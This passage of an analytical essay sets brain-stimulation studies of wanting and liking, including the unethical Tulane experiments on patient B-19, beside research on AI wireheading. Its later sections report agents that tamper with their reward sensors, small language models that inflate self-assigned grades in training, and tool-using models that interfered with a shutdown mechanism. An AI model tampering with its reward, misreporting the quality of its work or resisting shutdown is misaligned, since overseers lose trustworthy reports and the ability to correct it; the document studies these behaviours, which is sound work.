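Robinson and Berridge say that most neuroscientists who study emotion no longer think dopamine causes pleasure, but they quote well-known addiction researchers who still write as if it does. Pleasure seems to depend on small areas of the brain. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) describes several "hedonic hotspots", where researchers can increase a rat's liking for sweet tastes by injecting tiny amounts of certain drugs.

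Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist at Oxford for much of his career, argues that wanting and liking have a common source. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023) sets out his theory that genes or learning specify that something is a reward, and that this specification explains both why an animal works for it and how the animal feels when it gets it. Evolution would then need only one mechanism for both. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) accepts that wanting and liking can occur separately, but says that this often involves artificial interference with dopamine. That is a good reason not to assume that people regularly want things they won't enjoy. But it gives little support to the old interpretation of the lever experiments, because stimulating the brain with an electrode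 is also artificial interference.

Animals will sometimes work hard for stimulation that exceeds natural brain activity. Dopamine neurons in rats typically fire 10 to 20 times a second when something unexpected happens. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) used light to make these neurons fire at chosen rates. At 20 pulses a second, rats pressed a lever when every press brought stimulation, but didn't keep up when each stimulation took an average of five or ten presses. At 50 pulses a second, well above the natural rate, they worked about as hard as they did for sugar pellets.

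The rats also seemed to seek the faster stimulation itself. When they heard the sound that had come before the stimulation, they pressed the lever that had produced it rather than the one for food. This complicates the idea that dopamine only makes other things attractive. But the rats' pressing doesn't show that the stimulation felt good, and the results at the lower rate suggest that experiments with strong stimulation are a poor guide to ordinary motivation.

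### What patients asked for

Patients, unlike rats, can report how stimulation feels. The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients at Tulane University in 1950. In *Electrical self-stimulation of the brain in man* (1963), he described a man who kept pressing a button because it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. The orgasm never came, and the man said that his sometimes frantic pressing was an attempt to reach it. Another patient most often pressed a button that irritated him, even though he enjoyed another one more. The irritating button made him feel that he was about to remember something, and he kept pressing it to bring the memory back.

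Heath's most famous patient was a depressed young man known as B-19, who had epilepsy and a history of drug use. Charles Moan and Heath described his treatment in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (1972). In three sessions, B-19 stimulated himself about 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times. The doctors reported that he felt intense euphoria, protested when they took the device away, and pleaded for a few more presses. Berridge has since argued that the reports are clearer evidence of sexual desire and an urge to press again than of pleasure. The reported euphoria is some evidence that B-19 felt pleasure, but the doctors had a stake in the treatment's success.

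The research also abused the patient. As the paper's title says, its purpose was to change his sexual orientation, and the doctors hired a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory while they recorded his brain activity. He was in their care, so it is doubtful that he could have refused freely. In his history of the Tulane programme (2000), Alan Baumeister estimates that it involved about 100 patients over three decades and notes a consensus that the experiments were unethical. B-19's pleas are evidence that he wanted to continue at the time, but nobody gave him a fair chance to consider whether he wanted a life organised around the button.

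*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman whose surgeons implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, though never an orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back.

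The sensations were pleasurable, so this isn't a case of wanting without any liking. But her pleas to her family suggest that, at least when she made them, she didn't think using the device was worth the harm it did her. When she demanded it back, she may have changed her mind, or she may have still thought it wasn't worth the harm but been unable to resist. We can't tell which from her behaviour alone.

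Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins report a much calmer case in *How happy is too happy?* (2012). A man had an implant in his nucleus accumbens, a region closely involved in reward, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. He rated his happiness and anxiety while his doctors adjusted the voltage. A higher setting made him extremely happy, but at the highest setting he felt overwhelmed and his anxiety returned. He and his doctors settled on a lower setting. The next day he said he felt well but wanted to be a little happier, and asked for a higher setting. The doctor refused because of the risks, and the man accepted this.

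He had felt the stronger stimulation and could describe it, but didn't plead for the maximum. His request also looks more like a considered preference than B-19's, because he made it when the strong stimulation was off and could discuss the reasons against it. Wanting to be a bit happier is natural, and many people who would refuse the experience machine would ask for the same thing.

### Muehlhauser's argument

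Luke Muehlhauser, who has written about rationality and AI, draws on the science of wanting and liking to argue against psychological hedonism. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) begins with an imagined machine that gives its user "beyond-orgasmic" pleasure for an abnormally long life. Its makers launch it into deep space, where nobody can interfere with it. Most people tell Muehlhauser they would refuse to use it. Since people can be wrong about what they want, he then turns to neuroscience, arguing roughly as follows.

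1. Pleasure can survive when the brain loses most of its dopamine, although wanting fades.
2. Extra dopamine makes animals want a reward more without making them like it more.
3. So wanting something isn't the same as expecting or feeling pleasure from it.
4. So people want things other than pleasure.

He adds an experiment in which rats wanted very salty water the first time they were short of salt. They had never enjoyed it before, so memories of past pleasure couldn't explain why they wanted it. But rats that need salt also like its taste, so the pleasure of tasting it might be the reason. The experiments with raised dopamine are better evidence, because they increase wanting without changing liking.

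The argument does show that some behaviour doesn't aim at pleasure. Someone who takes a drug she craves but no longer expects to enjoy is a counterexample to the claim that people act only for expected pleasure or relief, unless she takes it to escape the discomfort of craving. Robinson and Berridge argue that escaping discomfort can't be the whole explanation, since people often relapse when they feel no distress.

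The last step is harder to defend because it uses "want" in two different senses, one for the pull that dopamine produces and the other for valuing something for its own sake. The cocaine users who pressed for a dose they thought was worthless didn't value it. A hedonist can say that her theory is about what people aim at when they think about it, and that cravings are closer to reflexes. The distinction between wanting and liking means that a person could value friendship or knowledge, but we would need other evidence to show that anyone does.

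The distinction could even be used against people who refuse the machine. If people can strongly want things that bring no pleasure and aren't worth having, perhaps the biologist's desire to solve the salamander problem is such a craving. We could test this by asking whether she still thinks the work is worth doing when she doesn't feel the desire, for example on a holiday when she has no urge to go near the laboratory. Unlike many people with an addiction, most people with a vocation would pass this test.

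One reader of Muehlhauser's essay replied that a better machine could stimulate wanting as well as liking. This would make its user crave what she was getting, but it wouldn't give her what she wanted before, such as a trip to Costa Rica. Another reader asked who argues that pleasure is good because people want nothing else. Mill came close to arguing this, but hedonists who don't rely on claims about what people want can accept all of Muehlhauser's neuroscience.

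### If the pleasure were purer

A defender of the machine can say that electrodes are crude because they often produce more wanting than liking, and that a device acting directly on the hedonic hotspots might give a pleasure far better than anything B-19 felt. One of Muehlhauser's readers predicted that the streets would be deserted if such a machine were easy to get. He pointed to the hold that the online game *World of Warcraft* has on its players, and thought that people greatly overestimate their willpower.

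He may be right about many people, but existing evidence doesn't support the claim that everyone would give in. Rats pressed steadily for stimulation at some brain sites but lost interest at others, and the man with the implant in his nucleus accumbens found the strongest setting too much. Robinson and Berridge report that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted to it. This evidence doesn't rule out an irresistible machine, because nobody has built a machine that produces lasting pleasure of the purest kind.

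If nobody could leave such a machine after one minute inside, that would show how strong its pull is, but not that pleasure had always been everyone's only final aim. Severe enough pain could make almost anyone betray a friend, and we wouldn't conclude that they had never cared about the friend. If the biologist expects the machine to overpower her in this way, she has a good reason to refuse even a short trial, just as someone may refuse to try heroin because they expect to enjoy it.

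The pleasure might also be the best thing that could happen to her, whether or not she could resist it. Someone inside the machine could tell us how good it feels. But if the machine had also changed what she cared about, her enthusiasm would again be weak evidence that nothing outside it is worth having.

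## Artificial agents that can alter their own reward

Experimenters have to infer what a rat wants from its behaviour, but the designer of an artificial agent can specify exactly what it maximises and then work out whether it would press the lever. Ring and Orseau did this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) for four idealised agents that can tamper with their own senses. They concluded that all but one would deceive themselves, although all four plan in the same way.

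### The delusion box

The agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect planner that no real computer could run. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, a an action and o an observation. The agent picks the action with the highest value, which two equations determine:

V(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · V(hao)

V(h) = w · u(h) + the highest V(ha) among the available actions.

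In the first equation, ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o if it does a, so the value of an action is an average over what might follow. The second equation adds the utility of the present moment, u(h), to the value of the best next action. The weight w sets how much each moment counts. By applying the equations repeatedly, the agent looks as far ahead as the weights allow. Reward and survival don't appear in the equations, because the designer chooses u.

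The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Along with each ordinary action, the agent can send the box a program that rewrites what the agent observes next. Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any way an agent could tamper with its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out reward. The four agents would use the box differently.

- The reward-seeker receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that number. It sets the box to report 1 every time.
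- The goal-seeker gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it gets more for being quick. It makes the box display those observations.
- The prediction-seeker gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeker gets utility for ruling out hypotheses about its environment. It doesn't keep using the box.

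### When the reward-seeker gives in

The reward-seeker may not be sure that there is a box. Let P be the probability that there is one, and r the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists. To estimate the value of leaving it alone, Ring and Orseau generously suppose that the agent would get the full reward of 1 if there were no box. Leaving it alone is then worth at most

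P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the agent gives in when it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it gets 0.9 on average, it has less to gain and may not give in until it is about 91% sure. It could give in when less sure than this, because the calculation's assumptions favour leaving the box alone. Unless its ordinary reward is perfect, enough evidence that the box exists will always persuade it.

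The goal-seeker can give in much earlier. Its utility halves with every step it takes, so if reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, faking is worth 128 times as much. It will try the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. Its goal is only a pattern of observations, whereas the biologist wants to find out how limbs regrow, and seeing a message on a screen that she had done so wouldn't be enough for her.

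### Why the knowledge-seeker stays out

Suppose the knowledge-seeker is considering eight equally likely hypotheses about the world outside the box. One well-chosen look at the world might rule out four of them, a second two more, and a third one more, leaving only one. If the agent instead watches images that it told the box to show, it rules out none, because every hypothesis predicts that the box will show those images, so it has to look at the world to gain the knowledge it wants.

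Ring and Orseau argue this only for an ideal version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. They expect that a version that has to learn this will eventually behave similarly. Their definition of knowledge also has a weakness, because the agent seeks observations it can't predict, and pure noise is unpredictable. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated agents in a small maze with a dispenser that paid out at random. Two that sought unpredictable observations found the dispenser and stayed there, after exploring about 66% of the maze on average. A third, which sought information about the maze itself, explored about 77%, and nearly 99% when it didn't assume there was only one dispenser.

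An agent can therefore refuse the box without any flaw in its planning. It only needs an aim that the box can't satisfy.

### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau then make their agents mortal by putting each agent's program inside the environment, which can overwrite it. They define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent values only survival, and it can be overcautious. If an action once led the environment to delete its program for a single step, it might avoid that action forever and never learn that the danger had passed.

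They argue that the best possible reward-seeker would behave exactly like this agent. Once the box is set to report 1, the reward-seeker can gain no more reward, and its only concern is that something might overwrite its program. The argument depends on several special assumptions.

- The only program that could replace the agent's own is a "simpleton" that always acts in the same way and sets the box to report 0.
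- Faking the reward doesn't hide any other information, so the agent can still watch for threats.
- The agent already knows how its environment works.

The reward is then 1 exactly when the original program is running, so the two agents have the same utility function. Ring and Orseau think the result applies more widely, but they call their claims "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard also notes that their arguments about the delusion box aren't complete proofs.

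This result doesn't support survivalism, because the reward-seeker protects its program only as a means to reward. If the replacement program also set the box to report 1, the reward-seeker would have no reason to resist being replaced, but the survival agent would still resist. The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to survive, but Ring and Orseau argue that it is not really a survival agent, since staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything.

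### Caring about the chessboard

Hibbard traces the self-deception to utility functions that depend only on what the agent observes. In his alternative, the agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from that model. He gives the example of his dogs. He cannot see them as he writes, but he believes, based on his mental model of the world, that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy.

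Hibbard illustrates the idea with three switches that follow a pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern breaks. The agent observes two of the switches and gets utility for matching the third. If it overwrote its observations, it would miss any breaks in the pattern, and after about 70 steps there would be an even chance of at least one. Its guesses would get worse, so it leaves its observations unaltered. Hibbard shows this for simple examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. He adds that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe.

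Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two designs in a game of chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Let B(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) the probability that the sensor then reports reward r. A reward agent chooses the action that maximises

Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r,

and a utility agent chooses the action that maximises

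Σ B(s | a) · u(s).

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of winning if it plays on. It could instead tamper with its sensor so that the sensor always reports 1, but this would use up its time and lose the game.

| | Play on | Tamper | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward agent | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | 1 | Tamper |
| Utility agent | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | −1 | Play on |

The agents agree about all the facts. The utility agent knows that its sensor would report a win, but it gives that report no weight. Each agent maximises an expected value, so each satisfies the axioms of decision theory. The reward agent tampers because its formula contains r where the utility agent's contains u(s), not because it is more rational.

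Aslanides also simulated a reward agent that could rewrite its own sensors. It searched a grid for a source of reward until it came within six steps of the square that would let it do this. It then went straight to that square. Afterwards every action brought the maximum reward, so the agent no longer had any incentive to do anything useful.

An agent whose utility is defined over states of the world can refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine, but it won't necessarily do so. Everitt and Hutter say that a reward agent would enter and a utility agent would not, but their own appendix shows that this is too simple. A sensor is part of the world, so a designer can give a utility agent a function that is highest when the sensor reports 1, and that agent will also tamper with the sensor. Similarly, a human hedonist cares about how she feels, which is a real state of affairs, and she can enter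 the machine without being wrong about how she feels.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, compares an agent that learns from reward to a hedonistic utilitarian, and its reward signal to pleasure. Both maximise something, but the agent maximises only its own signal, which need not be a feeling. Its behaviour is therefore poor evidence about the value of pleasure.

### What a utility agent needs

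A utility agent can go badly wrong if its model of the world is inaccurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He thinks an agent with such a poor model will have simpler problems than wireheading. Smaller errors also matter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a learned model is only an approximation, so a utility function calculated from it only approximates what the designers intended.

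The designers also have to specify what they want. This is easy for chess, but harder if they want the agent to keep a man called John Smith healthy. The agent has to find what corresponds to "John Smith" and "healthy" in its learned model, and it may fail to find either. If the model is a neural network, the designers may be unable to check whether the agent has found the right things, because they can't easily read how the network represents the world. Reward avoids this difficulty, since a person can reward good results without defining them.

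Everitt and Hutter try to combine the two approaches by having the agent treat reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. This alone doesn't prevent tampering. Suppose a chess program estimates a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1, and it can avoid losing by taking an option worth 0. It could lose on purpose, set its sensor to report 1, and treat that report as proof that losing is good.

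Everitt and Hutter propose forbidding any action that would make the agent expect different rewards from those its present beliefs about the utility function imply. They compare this to looking in a fridge, where seeing milk should affect what you believe, but deciding to look should not, and neither should holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Under this rule, losing has an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the program takes the option worth 0. Everitt and Hutter prove that the rule removes the incentive to tamper, but only for an agent that makes a single choice. They leave open how to give the agent suitable starting beliefs.

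### Language models that grade themselves

These results describe ideal planners. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested something similar on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence each. Africa and Ting trained them for 500 rounds under three conditions.

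- In the control condition, the reward was an outside measure of how good the answer was.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

On summaries, the Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 in the self-grading condition, but its accuracy was only about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Averaged over the answers, grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the self-grading condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, so the models were overconfident even without an incentive to inflate their grades. With self-grading, the gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews, perhaps because the right answer is clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn both to do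 the task and to exaggerate.

The honest and self-grading conditions make a good comparison because the models graded themselves in both and only the source of the reward differed. But the experiment used two small models and let them tamper with their reward simply by writing a high number. It shows that this kind of training produces inflated grades, but it doesn't show that the models wanted reward.

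### Why training by reward doesn't settle what a system values

The training method makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward than its recent average. If the average is 0.6, a model that gives itself 0.9 becomes more likely to give similar grades, and one that gives itself 0.4 becomes less likely to. This works whether or not the model knows that a reward exists. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast, uses the box because it predicts what the box will do. A language model could learn a habit of giving itself high grades without having any aim that the habit serves.

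Even if training gives a system aims, the reward may not be one of them. Suppose a designer rewards a chess program for winning. The program might come to value winning, a sensor's report of a win, or the sight of a trapped king. While the sensor works and the program has no way to tamper with it, all three aims lead to the same moves and earn the same reward, so nobody can tell from the training record which one the program has. Similarly, natural selection favoured fitness but produced animals that want food and company.

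Training could also produce a system that does seek reward, particularly if the system can figure out how it is being trained. To find out whether it does, we would have to give it a chance to tamper with its reward or examine how it makes decisions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, also warn against confusing the reward used to train a language model with the model's own values, which they tried to measure directly.

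### Are language models' preferences coherent?

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would form circles about 25% of the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports that models' choices between risky options rarely form circles, although their attitudes to risk vary nearly fourfold between model families.

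These results concern what models say they would choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. The models tended to prefer explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and technical work to real estate. They also favoured tasks whose ideal answers resembled the text they produce when left to write freely, which the researchers call a preference for "leisure". More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and training objectives didn't explain many of them. If these dispositions count as preferences, models prefer some things that are neither survival nor reward, though perhaps only because some kinds of text are easier for them to produce.

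Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for what they say they prefer. They first had seven models rank outcomes, including policies and the number of lives saved in different countries. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

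| What changed | How often the entry won | Models and tasks with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Telling the model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The prospect of a preferred outcome made almost no difference to how well the models wrote. A simple appeal for effort did improve their writing, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The models also wrote worse when the money would go to a harmful cause, so they were taking into account what winning would lead to. They may not have believed in the sponsor, and a real preference doesn't always make people work harder. But the study shows that a model can rank outcomes consistently without treating them as goals in other situations.

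### Trading points for pleasure or survival

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, had models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and got that many points. They told the models to get as many points as possible, but also told them either that choosing 3 would cause pain or that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, switched away from 3 in at least one version once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain and tended to prefer points to pleasure, regardless of intensity.

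The models were probably not responding to pleasure itself. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) repeated the game with a model called Gemma. When the instructions gave the pleasure's intensity as a number from 1 to 10, Gemma chose pleasure about 98% of the time. When they used words, from "extremely mild" to "exhilarating", it chose pleasure once in 400 answers. An agent that wanted pleasure would be unlikely to stop choosing it because its intensity was described in words.

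In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain and pleasure with consequences that might matter more to an AI system. For example, choosing 3 could lead to shutdown, deletion or closer human oversight, and choosing 2 could bring free time. They varied the intensity of the consequences from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times. Of 48 combinations of a model and a consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and the researchers judged only five (10.4%) to be meaningfully coherent, though their introduction gives 8.3%. This is evidence against a general drive to survive in these models, but not strong evidence, because the models were told to maximise points and one that ignores an imaginary shutdown may simply be following that instruction.

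Prices can be just as hard to interpret. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models had to pay ten times as much to enter a room with their favourite content as one with content they disliked. The paper acknowledges that some models may have chosen by price alone.

Training also affects how models answer questions about pain. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a test in which researchers strengthen a pattern inside a model linked to expressions of pain, then offer the model buttons, much as experimenters offer painkillers to injured animals. At first the models nearly always replied that an AI doesn't feel pain, so the researchers trained them to stop saying so. The original denials are weak evidence that the models feel no pain, because earlier training may have produced them, but removing the denials doesn't show that the models feel pain.

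*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions tests in which models with access to software tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also cautions that, in its own test, a model's choice to keep running doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. A better test would let the model finish its task first, so that it no longer needed to keep running for that purpose, and then check whether it still resisted shutdown.
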